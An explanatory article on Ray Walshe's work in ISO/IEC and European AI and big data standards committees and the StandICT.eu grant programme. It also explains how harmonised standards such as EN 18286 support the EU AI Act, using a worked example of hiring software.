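# Ray Walshe on European and international AI standardisation

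## Who is Ray Walshe, and what did he do in international standards committees?

Ray Walshe is an assistant professor of computing at Dublin City University (DCU) in Ireland and an editor of international standards for data. A standard is a published document in which a committee sets out, by consensus, a common way of doing something, such as sizing shipping containers or defining a technical term. From the mid-2010s until at least 2023, Walshe worked in committees that write standards for big data, AI, the Internet of Things and the governance of information technology. He also held senior posts in StandICT.eu, a series of EU-funded projects that pay European experts to work on standards.

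The work affects AI governance because AI laws tend to leave out technical detail. The EU's AI Act sets duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as duties on data quality, but largely leaves it to standards to specify how companies can meet them. A few hundred people, in committees most of the public has never heard of, therefore settle questions that legislators left open.

### From Ericsson to Dublin City University

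Walshe took an honours degree in electronic engineering at the University of Limerick, according to a biography from StandICT.eu. He then worked as a software engineer, consultant and project manager for Ericsson, Siemens and Software and Systems Engineering Limited. In 1995 he joined DCU's School of Computing. According to ADAPT's *Asst Prof Ray Walshe*, by 2021 he was teaching AI, the Internet of Things and data governance there, from undergraduate to doctoral level, and was a senior researcher at ADAPT, a research centre with a base at DCU.

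Most of his outside appointments came after 2016. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE put him on its European public policy committee for information and communications technology (ICT), where he led the working group on AI. In 2020 he joined ONE AI, the expert network that advises the OECD on AI policy; OECD's *Ray Walshe* now lists him as a former participant. In 2021 and 2022 he chaired the standards task force of the Big Data Value Association, a European body of companies and research groups, and he later sat on its board. ADAPT (2022) announced in July 2022 that he had become vice president of the European Academy for Standardisation, founded in Hamburg in 1993 to promote research and teaching on standards. An undated conference biography, *Ray Walshe*, also lists a seat on DCU's governing authority in 2023.

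Most of these posts are advisory. Separate committees write the international standards, and people normally join them through a national standards body.

### How countries write a standard together

ISO and IEC, two organisations in Geneva, share a committee for information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittees have published 3,666 standards since 1987, and about 4,500 experts take part, according to NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2025*. Subcommittee 42, or SC 42, handles AI. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run jointly. JTC 21's job is to support EU legislation and consider which international standards Europe should adopt. In July 2026 SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in progress, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in progress, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.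 Many of JTC 21's standards are adoptions of international ones, according to NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2024*.

National standards bodies vote in SC 42, and Ireland's is the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). For each international committee it follows, NSAI keeps a "mirror committee" of Irish experts, who study the drafts and decide how Ireland will vote. One mirror committee, with 46 members in 2025, covers both SC 42 and JTC 21. David Filip chaired it in 2021 and in 2022, when he worked at Huawei. NSAI did not name its chairs for other years. Walshe chaired a different mirror committee, for the Internet of Things and digital twins (computer models that track a physical object), which NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2021* describes as newly re-established.

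A new standard starts as a proposal. If enough countries support it, a working group takes it on and appoints an editor, who assembles a draft from the experts' contributions. The draft then passes through stages such as "committee draft", "enquiry draft" and "final draft International Standard", the terms used in the ISO/IEC rulebook that Metanorma reproduces as a sample. Countries vote and send comments along the way, and the editor and the working group have to deal with the comments before the draft advances. The process is slow and involves a lot of reading. The Irish AI mirror committee alone had 63 ballots to consider in 2022, according to a chart in NSAI's *ICTSCC Annual Report 2022*. NSAI has a default voting policy so that Ireland meets its obligations as a participating member.

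A 2016 ballot shows what "consensus" can mean in practice. That March, JTC 1's working group on big data, WG 9, produced a committee draft of ISO/IEC 20546, which defines the field's vocabulary. Of the 31 countries, nine approved the draft as it stood, five approved it with comments, two disapproved with comments, and fifteen abstained. Fewer than half had approved it, but abstentions do not count towards the result, so the draft passed by fourteen votes to two.

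ISO and IEC require more than a majority vote. They define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on points of substance, so a committee doesn't need unanimity but must try to answer its critics before it outvotes them. WG 9 held teleconferences on 15 and 30 August to go through all the comments, revised the text, and planned a second committee draft for its meeting at the end of the year. The vocabulary finally came out in 2019.

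Seven countries had sent comments with their votes, and those comments drove the revision. The fifteen that abstained and the nine that approved the text unchanged had no such effect. Countries gain influence in this system by having someone who reads the draft closely and turns up to argue about it. Walshe filled that role for Ireland on big data, and in 2016 he headed its delegation to WG 9.

### From big data to AI

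JTC 1 had set up a study group on big data in November 2013 and replaced it a year later with WG 9, led by Wo Chang of the US standards agency NIST. Under its terms of reference, given in JTC 1's *WG 9 Big Data*, WG 9 was to write the foundational documents, chiefly a vocabulary and a reference architecture, for other groups to build on.

Walshe started a series of workshops as part of WG 9's outreach, according to an interview by Michel (2017). WG 9 used them to publicise its work and recruit experts. The workshop alongside the March 2016 meeting in Dublin had 16 speakers and more than 50 participants, and one in Beijing that July drew more than 80.

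In 2017 JTC 1 created SC 42, transferred the whole big data programme to it and disbanded WG 9. The documents Walshe was working on therefore moved to an AI committee, but their subject did not change. A biography that describes him as an SC 42 editor is accurate, but the standards he edited are about data systems in general, and WG 9 had begun drafting them before SC 42 existed.

### What is in ISO/IEC 20547

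The main product of this programme is ISO/IEC 20547, a five-part series on big data reference architecture. A reference architecture is a general model of the roles, activities and components of a type of system, which people use to describe and compare real systems. Parts 3 and 4 are full standards, while Parts 1, 2 and 5 are technical reports, which inform readers without setting requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 1* (2020) explains how to apply the model to a particular problem. Part 4 covers security and privacy, and Part 5 maps existing standards and the gaps between them.

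Part 2 is a collection of use cases. In June 2013 NIST opened a public working group on big data, which asked people to describe real or planned systems on a form with 26 fields. The group collected 51 use cases, including medical records, Netflix, cargo shipping, self-driving cars and the Large Hadron Collider. The drafters used these to identify technical considerations that a general model should cover. By July 2016 the draft of Part 2 was more than 300 pages long.

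The sample was not representative. Contributors volunteered their cases and NIST did little editing, so the entries differ in scope and detail. Ten came from health care and the life sciences, ten from the earth and polar sciences, and one from energy. The sample is probably good enough for listing what a big data system might need to do, but it is weak evidence of how common those needs are.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture — Part 3* (2020) contains the model itself, which describes a system through a "user view" of who does what and a "functional view" of the technology that does it. Suppose a hospital shares chest scans with a company training an AI model to detect tumours, and the company rents computing power from a cloud firm.

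In the user view, the hospital is the "big data provider". The AI company is the "big data application provider", a role with five sub-roles:

- **Collection:** the company locates the scans, captures them in a form its systems can handle, and stores or buffers them.
- **Preparation:** it converts file formats, validates the scans (against privacy constraints, among others), corrects errors and combines records.
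- **Analytics:** it applies the analytic logic, which here means the AI model.
- **Visualisation:** it formats the results so that a radiologist can read them.
- **Access:** it moves data in and out securely and without corruption.

The cloud firm is the "big data framework provider". It supplies the machines, distributes the data across them and runs the processing. It can process the data in large batches, which would suit training, or as a continuous stream if the finished model has to read scans as soon as they arrive.

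Somebody also has to define the requirements for the whole system, including security and privacy, and monitor whether the system meets them. Part 3 calls this sub-role the "system orchestrator". An auditor may have to check the data sources, the operations and the handling of privacy. One party can hold several roles, so the hospital might also be the orchestrator, and it becomes a "big data consumer" once its radiologists start using the results.

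The functional view divides the same project's software and hardware into layers. The application layer contains the tools that clean and analyse the scans, the processing layer contains the engines that run batch or stream jobs, the platform layer contains the software that organises the data, and the resource layer contains the servers and networks. Functions that several layers share, such as access control, form a separate group.

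The components in the functional view carry out the activities in the user view, so the architect can check one view against the other. For example, if the user view includes the company validating scans for privacy but no component in the functional view performs the validation, the architect can spot the omission before the first scan leaves the hospital.

### What this does for AI, and what it leaves open

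AI systems depend on data that pass through several organisations, and when something goes wrong each can blame the next. A shared list of roles makes it harder to leave a job unassigned. A hospital could use it to draft a contract, or to compare two bidders who describe similar products in different words. ISO/IEC says one purpose of the model is to help government departments and other customers compare systems.

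Chang, who had convened the work since 2014, put the case more strongly when the series was complete. In *Big Data Update* (2020), an announcement from the American standards institute ANSI, he predicted that the series would increase trust across the industry and help ensure that people use big data technologies "safely and effectively". This was a hope expressed at the launch, and he gave no figures on use.

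The model also leaves much unregulated, mostly by design. It does not prescribe solutions, and ISO/IEC put the implementation and deployment of real systems outside its scope. It does not establish whether the hospital may lawfully share the scans, or whether the patients in them resemble those the diagnostic model will later diagnose. It sets no limit on how many tumours the diagnostic model may miss. The auditor works to "a specified set of audit criteria", but others have to set those criteria.

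Part 3 covers AI only briefly. It divides data preparation into four activities but has only one for analytics, "associate analytic logic", which has to cover choosing, training and testing a model. SC 42 has since addressed some of these gaps in other documents, including a series on data quality for machine learning, a series on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI. Walshe's editorial record does not include them. Marta Janczarski was the Irish project editor on ISO/IEC 42001 in 2021.

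### Which parts Walshe edited

WG 9's list of editors from 2016 and Walshe's later biography agree on most of the series, with one exception.

| Part | Subject | Published | Walshe's role in 2016 | Role in his later biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Framework and application process | 2020 | Co-editor | Editor |
| 2 | Use cases and derived requirements | 2018 | Lead editor | Editor |
| 3 | Reference architecture | 2020 | Lead editor | Lead editor |
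| 4 | Security and privacy | 2020 | None | None |
| 5 | Standards roadmap | 2018 | None | Editor |

Walshe did not edit Part 4, because JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, wrote it. The disagreement concerns Part 5. Walshe was not one of its editors in 2016, when David Boyd of the United States was lead editor and Toshihiro Suzuki of Japan and Abdellatif Benjelloun Touimi of the United Kingdom were co-editors.

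The published documents do not show whether Walshe edited Part 5, because ISO and IEC credit committees rather than individual editors. The foreword to Part 3, for example, names only SC 42. Both records could be right, since ISO/IEC's *Information technology - Big data reference architecture - Part 5* appeared in February 2018 and Walshe could have joined after the 2016 list. But only the biography names him as an editor of Part 5, whereas two separate records name him as an editor of Parts 1, 2 and 3.

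Walshe was lead editor of Part 3, not its author. He had co-editors from the United States, China and Japan, and national bodies commented and voted on the text. An editor has real influence over structure and wording, including that of compromises, but cannot add what the national bodies will not accept.

### Between the committees and the regulators

Walshe's other committee roles had more to do with connecting institutions than with drafting. In 2021 he became convenor, or chair, of the IT governance working group in SC 40, another JTC 1 subcommittee. NSAI called this a key leadership role. His term seems to have ended by 2024, when NSAI's list of Irish posts included the group's secretariat but no longer its convenor.

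His later biography also lists him as SC 42's liaison to the European Commission. A liaison carries information between two bodies and has no vote in that role. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards to support EU laws, and those bodies may adopt SC 42's texts for this purpose. The liaison therefore helps SC 42 learn early what a law will require, and helps the Commission learn which standards already exist. The Commission is also a liaison organisation to JTC 1 itself, and JTC 1 (2026) lists it as one for the São Paulo plenary that May.

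It is harder to establish what Walshe did in the position. NSAI lists the liaison between JTC 1 and the Commission among the posts that Irish experts held in 2025, but does not name the holder. That post covers all of JTC 1, while Walshe's biography refers to SC 42, so they may not be the same job, and he may no longer hold either.

In the last of these roles, Walshe represented SC 42 in AG 15, JTC 1's advisory group on standards and regulation. According to JTC 1's *Standards and Regulations*, the group's delegates started by drawing up a long list of possible topics at a meeting in Russia in November 2017, found it unmanageable, and argued until May 2018 before cutting it down. This left the group with the narrower task of collecting good practice on how governments use standards in regulation and procurement.

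In a January 2023 summary report, JTC 1 (2023) distinguished standards bodies, which develop standards, from regulators, which make and apply rules and may use standards to support them. It also called for more cooperation between the two. As SC 42's representative, Walshe was in a position to raise the AI committee's concerns in that discussion, though nothing on record links him to particular passages. JTC 1 (2023) re-established the group later that year, and it was still active in 2024.

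## What is StandICT.eu, and what part did Walshe play in it?

StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that pays experts to work on standards. It began in 2018 and is now in its fourth edition. Walshe chaired its advisory group and directed its observatory, which catalogues standards. The Italian firm Trust-IT has coordinated the programme throughout, jointly with DCU from 2023 to 2025.

### Who can afford to write standards

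Committees don't pay most of the people who write standards. Their employers give them the time and cover their travel, or they work unpaid. A large company can justify the expense because a standard that fits its existing products saves it money. A lecturer or a three-person firm will find it harder to justify a week of meetings abroad, so the people who can afford to attend have more say over the result.

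The programme's founders set out to encourage Europeans to join. In StandICT.eu's *Legacy & Road Ahead to 2023* (2020), project coordinator Silvana Muscella says they soon found that many Europeans were already active, but often as volunteers and "on an ad-hoc basis", because they lacked funds.

In StandICT.eu's *Europe's contributions to ICT Standardisation globally*, Friedbert Berens, a consultant who worked on standards for communication between vehicles, complained that telecoms and Wi-Fi companies had too much influence on committees and the rail and car industries too little. Luis Miguel Contreras Murillo made a similar point about non-European manufacturers at the IETF, which writes the internet's core protocols. Both were early grant holders, so they had a reason to describe a problem that grants would solve. Contreras also worked for Telefónica, which could presumably have paid for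 his travel.

The EU has strategic motives as well as a concern for fair access. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an account of the third edition in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, argues that whoever establishes tomorrow's favoured standards "will gain competitive power and digital sovereignty". The grants accordingly go to residents of the EU and associated countries, so an expert in Brazil or Kenya with the same lack of money cannot apply.

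### How a grant works

The rules vary slightly between editions. Under StandICT.eu's *Guidelines for Applicants to Fellowship* (2024), each call stayed open for 60 days. Applicants described the committee work they planned and its cost. They could charge up to €450 a day for their own labour, plus travel, registration and membership fees. The most common type of grant ran for up to six months and paid at most €10,000, enough for about 22 days of work at the top daily rate if none of it went on travel.

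The project partners removed ineligible applications and sent the rest to outside evaluators. Three evaluators independently scored each one from 1 to 10. Soundness and expected impact together counted for 30% of the score, technical quality for 30%, and the applicant's experience and the proposal's economics for 20% each. A fourth evaluator checked the quality of the assessment. The process took about 35 days, and rejected applicants could challenge the procedure but not the evaluators' technical judgement. In the current edition, evaluators may not apply for grants, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call for External Pool of Evaluators*.

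StandICT.eu calls the successful applicants Fellows. They may chair a working group, edit a draft, comment on one or just attend. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* reports, for example, that Adrian Byrne of the Irish AI centre CeADAR worked on a document about managing bias in AI systems. In the same publication, Anita Prinzie explains that she reviewed two draft standards for the AI Act, on trustworthiness and risk management, with small companies in mind.

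A Fellow on a six-month grant filed an interim report after three months and a final report at the end. Once the team had validated the results, DCU paid a lump sum without asking for timesheets or invoices. Most Fellows were paid only after the work was over, but they could ask for part of the money earlier if they tied the request to a milestone and showed evidence of need, such as a travel bill.

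The first call of the second edition attracted 96 eligible applications requesting almost €897,000, about three times the €300,000 available, according to Osimanti's *Call Monitoring Report* (2021). The evaluators funded 36 of them, and the lowest successful score was 8.30.

### The observatory, the working groups and the academy

Grants are the largest part of the programme, but the first edition also built a searchable list of about 1,000 standards. The second edition turned this list into the EU Observatory for ICT Standards (EUOS), which opened in March 2021. EUOS gives experts one place to look up who has written a standard on a subject and who is working on one.

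Sources give different figures for the repository's size. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Supporting international standards development through collaboration* puts it at more than 5,000 standards during the second edition. CORDIS reported 2,851 records in June 2024, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The legacy of StandICT.eu 2026* mentions 2,040 "selected" standards at the end of the third edition. These figures may count different things, but neither of the later two reaches the third edition's target of more than 4,000.

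Technical working groups supply the expertise behind the catalogue. According to *The EU Standardisation Booster* (Walshe, 2022), EUOS had 11 groups with more than 100 experts in 2022, covering subjects including AI, blockchain, cybersecurity and robotics. Each group starts with a "landscape report" listing the standards in its field, and is then supposed to write a "gap analysis" identifying what is missing.

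The eleventh group was the academy, which collects teaching material about standards for students and newcomers. Walshe was a member in 2022, along with an NSAI official and representatives of consumers, trade unions and NATO, according to *AI and Data Governance and Standards* (Walshe, 2022). The first version of the academy only pointed to other organisations' material, but the next version, in the third edition, consists mostly of the partners' own. The third edition also tried out a mentoring scheme, which made more than 140 matches between newcomers and experienced experts.

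### Four editions, and who ran them

The projects carry confusing names. "StandICT.eu 2026", for instance, ended in December 2025.

| Edition | Period | Money for grants | Calls | Coordination | Applications funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StandICT.eu | January 2018 to February 2020 | Over €1 million (inferred from the total since 2018) | 8 | Trust-IT | 239 of 501 |
| StandICT.eu 2023 | September 2020 to August 2023 | €3 million | 10 | Trust-IT | About 333 of 693 |
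| StandICT.eu 2026 | January 2023 to December 2025 | €2.9 million | 9 | Trust-IT (technical), DCU (financial) | 342 of 961 |
| StandICT.eu 2029 | October 2025 to 2028 | €4.2 million | 6 | Trust-IT | 153 of 308 in the first two calls |

DCU was a partner in the second edition, according to CORDIS, and its role grew in the third. StandICT.eu names DCU as financial coordinator and Trust-IT as technical coordinator for that edition, with DCU also leading the work on the observatory. The project's CORDIS entry reflects this split, describing Trust-IT as coordinating the project but giving a Dublin address for the coordinator.

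CORDIS lists Trust-IT as coordinator of the current edition and DCU as one of the partners. Trust-IT also runs the calls and the grants platform, according to Trust-IT Services' *StandICT.eu 2029*. This edition has fewer calls with more money in each, and can pay up to €50,000 towards hosting an international standards meeting in Europe.

### Walshe's posts

Walshe's first documented post with StandICT.eu was chair of the External Advisory Group, which he took over from Emmanuel Darmois in the first edition's second year. The group included people from standards bodies, industry and the Commission, and it helped choose priorities. According to his own slides, Walshe was still chair in 2022, but Harshvardhan Pandit chaired the group in the third edition.

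Walshe's most substantial post was director of EUOS, in 2021 and 2022. ADAPT also lists him around that time as chair of the observatory's Foresight Committee and as a research partner in the second edition. In March 2021 he checked the first report on the grants for DCU before Trust-IT submitted it.

In July 2022, ADAPT announced that Walshe "chairs" StandICT.eu itself. This is probably shorthand for chairing its advisory group, since Muscella, Trust-IT's chief executive, signed as project coordinator in both the first and third editions.

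### The 2021 catalogue of AI standards

The observatory's first landscape report, published in May 2021, was about AI. StandICT.eu's *Report of TWG AI* lists Lindsay Frost as editor and Walshe and Muscella as series editors, and credits Frost and Walshe with coordinating the working group. Four Fellows contributed: Patrick Bezombes, Sebastian Hallensleben, Francisco Medeiros and Adam Leon Smith. The report was timely, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April and CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

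The method was simple. The group gathered documents from standards bodies, governments and other organisations into a database, took titles and summaries from public sources, and gave each document a category. The report is a snapshot of that database. Its ten categories are:

- **Analysis:** roadmaps, landscapes and political or social goals.
- **Fundamental:** definitions, use cases and reference architectures.
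- **Ethics:** trustworthiness, transparency, bias and accountability.
- **Governance:** policy, regulation and liability.
- **Data:** quality, usage and provenance.
- **Security:** cybersecurity, privacy and risk analysis.
- **Algorithms:** types of machine learning.
- **Protocols:** how systems exchange information and control signals.
- **Life-cycle management:** testing, certification, deployment and operation.
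- **Citizen:** effects on society and the public's view of them.

The group included a wide range of material, from technical standards to policy documents from the OECD and the G20. One entry is an architecture for augmented reality whose summary does not mention AI. The group also made mistakes. For example, the first entry is CEN and CENELEC's roadmap for AI standards, but its summary is about what "federal agencies" should do, so it evidently belongs to an American document. The group expected errors and asked readers to report them.

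The catalogue helps readers find out whether a standard exists, but it is less useful for deciding whether to rely on one, because the group did not try to judge which documents were fit for purpose. The group left that to a later gap analysis, for which Frost posed several questions. Where are the standards for monitoring the reliability of AI systems? How can developers detect bias in training data, or prove that a system is robust? How should anyone test a system that keeps changing after release? Can one general method of testing and certification work, or will every application need its own slow and expensive safety tests?

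These were the right questions, and several correspond to duties in the AI Act. The observatory was slow to answer them. According to CORDIS, the working groups produced gap analyses "for the first time" in the third edition, on topics such as virtual cities, edge computing with the Internet of Things, and digital product passports.

### What the programme told the Commission

The second edition ended with advice to policymakers, *Future Recommendations, Priorities and Considerations in ICT Standardisation in Europe* (Muscella, Osimanti and colleagues, 2023), which drew mainly on the work of the observatory, its Foresight Committee and the advisory group. Walshe had led all three but is not one of the authors, although three of his colleagues at DCU are.

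On AI, they recommended research into several approaches at once, practical benchmarks written into specifications, and user interfaces that make people aware that AI can be wrong. They wanted future standards to help companies looking for good technical practice as well as regulators, including through harmonised standards for the AI Act. They also urged the Commission to require that the standards it requests be usable in open-source software, because so much European software depends on open-source components.

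Muscella and colleagues raised two broader problems that paying experts to write more standards, as StandICT.eu does, will not solve. They warned of a "standards explosion" that has outgrown the institutions meant to manage it. Training more experts might help for a while, they wrote, and projects like StandICT.eu do help to connect working groups, but the system will soon need a more fundamental change. They also pointed out that many companies, especially small ones, make poor use of existing standards, and suggested that governments require relevant standards when they buy things.

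### What the 2023–2025 grants produced

The third edition received 961 applications and funded 342, at a cost of just over €2.9 million, according to StandICT.eu. The average grant was about €8,550. AI received the most grants, with 66, followed by cybersecurity with 60. Applications had risen by almost 39% since the second edition while the budget stayed about the same, so the success rate fell from 48% to 36%.

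Small and medium-sized companies received 109 grants, universities and research bodies 99, and IT consultancies and developers 85. Together these groups received 86% of all grants, which suggests that the money mostly went to organisations that struggle to pay for standards work. Women made up 22% of the Fellows.

The programme credits its Fellows with 243 contributions to new standards, 84 contributions to revisions and help in starting 47 working groups. Its first three editions funded about 914 applications between them. Trust-IT and the DIGITAL SME Alliance both say that StandICT.eu has supported more than 900 experts since 2018, but that seems to be the number of grants, and one person can hold several. In the first edition, 178 people shared 239 grants.

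Claims about how many Fellows held leadership posts vary even more. The DIGITAL SME Alliance says almost half of the third edition's Fellows held posts such as chair or convenor, but StandICT.eu counts 82, or 24% of the grants. The lower figure is more plausible, because the shares in the first two calls of the current edition were 29% and 26%.

None of this shows how far the Fellows changed the text of a standard. A "contribution" could be a whole new clause or a comment that the committee rejected. The numbers are probably self-reported, since Fellows describe their contributions in the final report, and those who may apply for another grant may have an incentive to exaggerate.

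Individual reports can be more informative. In StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* (2023), the Danish expert Erik Andersen wrote that his project had resulted in the second edition of a standard on replacing old encryption methods. The new edition is a definite outcome, and as project editor Andersen was well placed to influence it. But a reader would have to compare the drafts to learn which provisions came from him, and would still not know whether he would have done the work without the grant.

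StandICT.eu could better test the effect of its funding by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, since the two groups should be similar apart from the money. It could check who was still active in a committee a year later and whose comments were included in the text. More openness from the standards bodies would also help. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

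### The 2026 call on AI

The current edition has tied its grants more closely to the AI Act. Its second call, open from 23 February to 24 April 2026, emphasised JTC 21 and the standards the Commission has requested for high-risk AI systems. CEPIS's *StandICT.eu 2029 Calls for Experts on AI and Key Digital Technologies* lists the urgent subjects as dataset governance, accuracy and robustness, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Long-term grants still paid up to €10,000, but Fellows now had nine months to do the work, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*.

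The evaluators funded 78 of 143 applications for a total of €675,953, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2*. Of the 78 grants, 34 were for AI, compared with 15 of 75 in the previous call, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1*. Almost half of the new Fellows had never held a StandICT.eu grant before. The minimum score fell from 7.29 to 7.04.

Some of the AI money may have gone to work other than standards for the AI Act. Applicants could still propose other work, and across all subjects, two thirds of the Fellows' activities were in global bodies such as ISO and IEC. Each grant can last up to nine months, so some of these Fellows are probably still doing their funded work.

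## How do standards support the EU AI Act, and what have Walshe and Ireland contributed?

Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are broad. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act gives no formula for judging this. The EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. A company that follows one can gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took effect in October 2026, 14 months after the deadline for the whole set.

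### From a legal duty to a standard

A harmonised standard takes shape in six steps:

1. The Act sets a duty, such as keeping records of what an AI system does.
2. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal request. It names the subjects to cover and the legal requirements the standards should address.
3. JTC 21 drafts the text. According to the European Commission, its own officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" and can point out problems early, but they do not draft.
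4. National standards bodies consult the public, send comments and vote. In Germany, DIN (2026) took comments on one draft for two months and sold copies from €149.80.
5. The Commission checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the Act.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which requirement.

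Once a standard is cited, the authorities presume that a system meeting it also meets the legal requirements listed in that annex. The main effect is to put the burden of proof on an authority that doubts the system, which has to show what is wrong with it. The authority can still rebut the presumption, which covers only what the standard covers. The European Commission therefore went too far when it wrote, in a reply to the Ombudsman, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

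Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company may use its own methods or an international standard instead, but it must then show, with technical documentation and test results, that these satisfy each duty under the Act. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to make that case, while small ones may have to guess what the authority will accept.

### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a firm with 40 employees sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as a key example of a high-risk use. Software that ranks people falls into this category, though a tool that only converted CVs into a common format might not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes clear that the firm would still have to document its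 reasoning and register such a tool.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, and each corresponds to something the firm has to do.

| Area | Example for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the software could harm applicants, and reduce those risks |
| Datasets | Check that the training CVs resemble those of the people who will apply, and look for bias |
| Record-keeping | Make the software log its operation automatically |
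| Transparency | Explain to employers what the software can and cannot do |
| Human oversight | Let a recruiter question and overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy | Choose a suitable measure of accuracy and publish the result to users |
| Robustness | Make sure an unusual CV layout does not upset the ranking |
| Cybersecurity | Stop applicants from manipulating the ranking with hidden text |
| Quality management | Keep written procedures for this work, and monitor the software after sale |
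| Conformity assessment | Check the software against the Act before selling it |

The standard now in force, EN 18286, covers quality management, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. Following it gives the firm the presumption for that article only. The firm could have excellent procedures and still train its software mostly on the CVs of people under 40. Until the EU cites a standard on datasets, the firm has to devise its own test of whether the data are representative and be ready to defend it.

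The 2026 amendment makes some of this easier. It lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option the original Act gave only to microenterprises, the smallest companies. The amendment also sets out when a firm may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The firm must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on monitoring a system after sale.

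The firm will also assess its own software. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments designate to assess products, so no independent assessor has to check the hiring software before it goes on sale. The content of the standards therefore matters a great deal, since they are the best benchmark the firm has.

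### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, in December 2023. Before it came out, Irish officials expected it to support the AI Act. NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023) described it as the intended basis for conformity assessment, and JTC 21 was already working to adopt it as a European standard.

The Commission normally prefers international standards, but in this case it wanted a new standard rather than ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2024 its AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, one of the Fellows behind the observatory's 2021 catalogue. The Commission explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

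The British standards body BSI (2026) identifies the gaps by comparing some of the duties in Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard that many manufacturers use.

| Duty under Article 17 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Generic product development | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
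| Data management | Nothing | Optional controls |
| Monitoring after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

Much of the problem is that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are optional. An organisation selects those that suit its own risks and objectives, whereas a company cannot choose which parts of Article 17 to obey. The standard is also mainly about whether an organisation manages AI in an orderly way, while the Act is about whether a particular product is safe and fair to the people it affects.

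Suppose the hiring firm discovers that its software has been unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants. Under the Act, it may have to report this to the authorities as a serious incident. On BSI's reading, a firm could fully meet ISO/IEC 42001 without having a procedure for making such reports. EN 18286 is meant to provide that procedure.

BSI does not regard EN 18286 as a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells certification, so it gains if companies want both, but its point is reasonable. ISO/IEC 42001 suits organisations anywhere in the world, including those that only use AI, while EN 18286 is for companies that provide AI systems under EU law. Because of the Commission's choice, a company selling in Europe and Asia may have to run two overlapping management systems.

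### How the timetable slipped

The Commission circulated a draft request in May 2022 and adopted the final version in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission drew up another request to reflect the final law. JTC 21 therefore spent more than a year working from a text that legislators were still rewriting, which probably accounts for some of the delay.

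In mid-July 2023, NSAI listed 19 JTC 21 projects, of which the committee had published only two. Nine of the 19, including both published ones, were adoptions of SC 42 documents. The rest included work on "AI-enhanced nudging" and on the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which was among the ten requested subjects.

The standards were due by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026 because they wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art and to ensure consensus. EN 18286 came first. Its German consultation closed on 20 April 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. StandICT.eu lists one of the people involved, its Fellow Christian Grafenauer of Germany, as a convenor.

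When CEN-CENELEC announced in July that EN 18286 "changes everything", the standard had changed little in law because the Commission had not yet cited it. The same announcement referred to the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging in the future tense. The Commission cited EN 18286 that autumn in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

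By then legislators had postponed the deadline for companies. The elected European Parliament had voted for rules under which most duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, signed that July, moved them back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A committee of experts, many of them unpaid, was writing the standards. The European Union said it postponed the duties mainly because the standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements.

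If the hiring firm puts a version on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Employers could still be using such software in 2029. The exemption may not last long, since companies update this kind of product often, though people will disagree about which updates count as significant.

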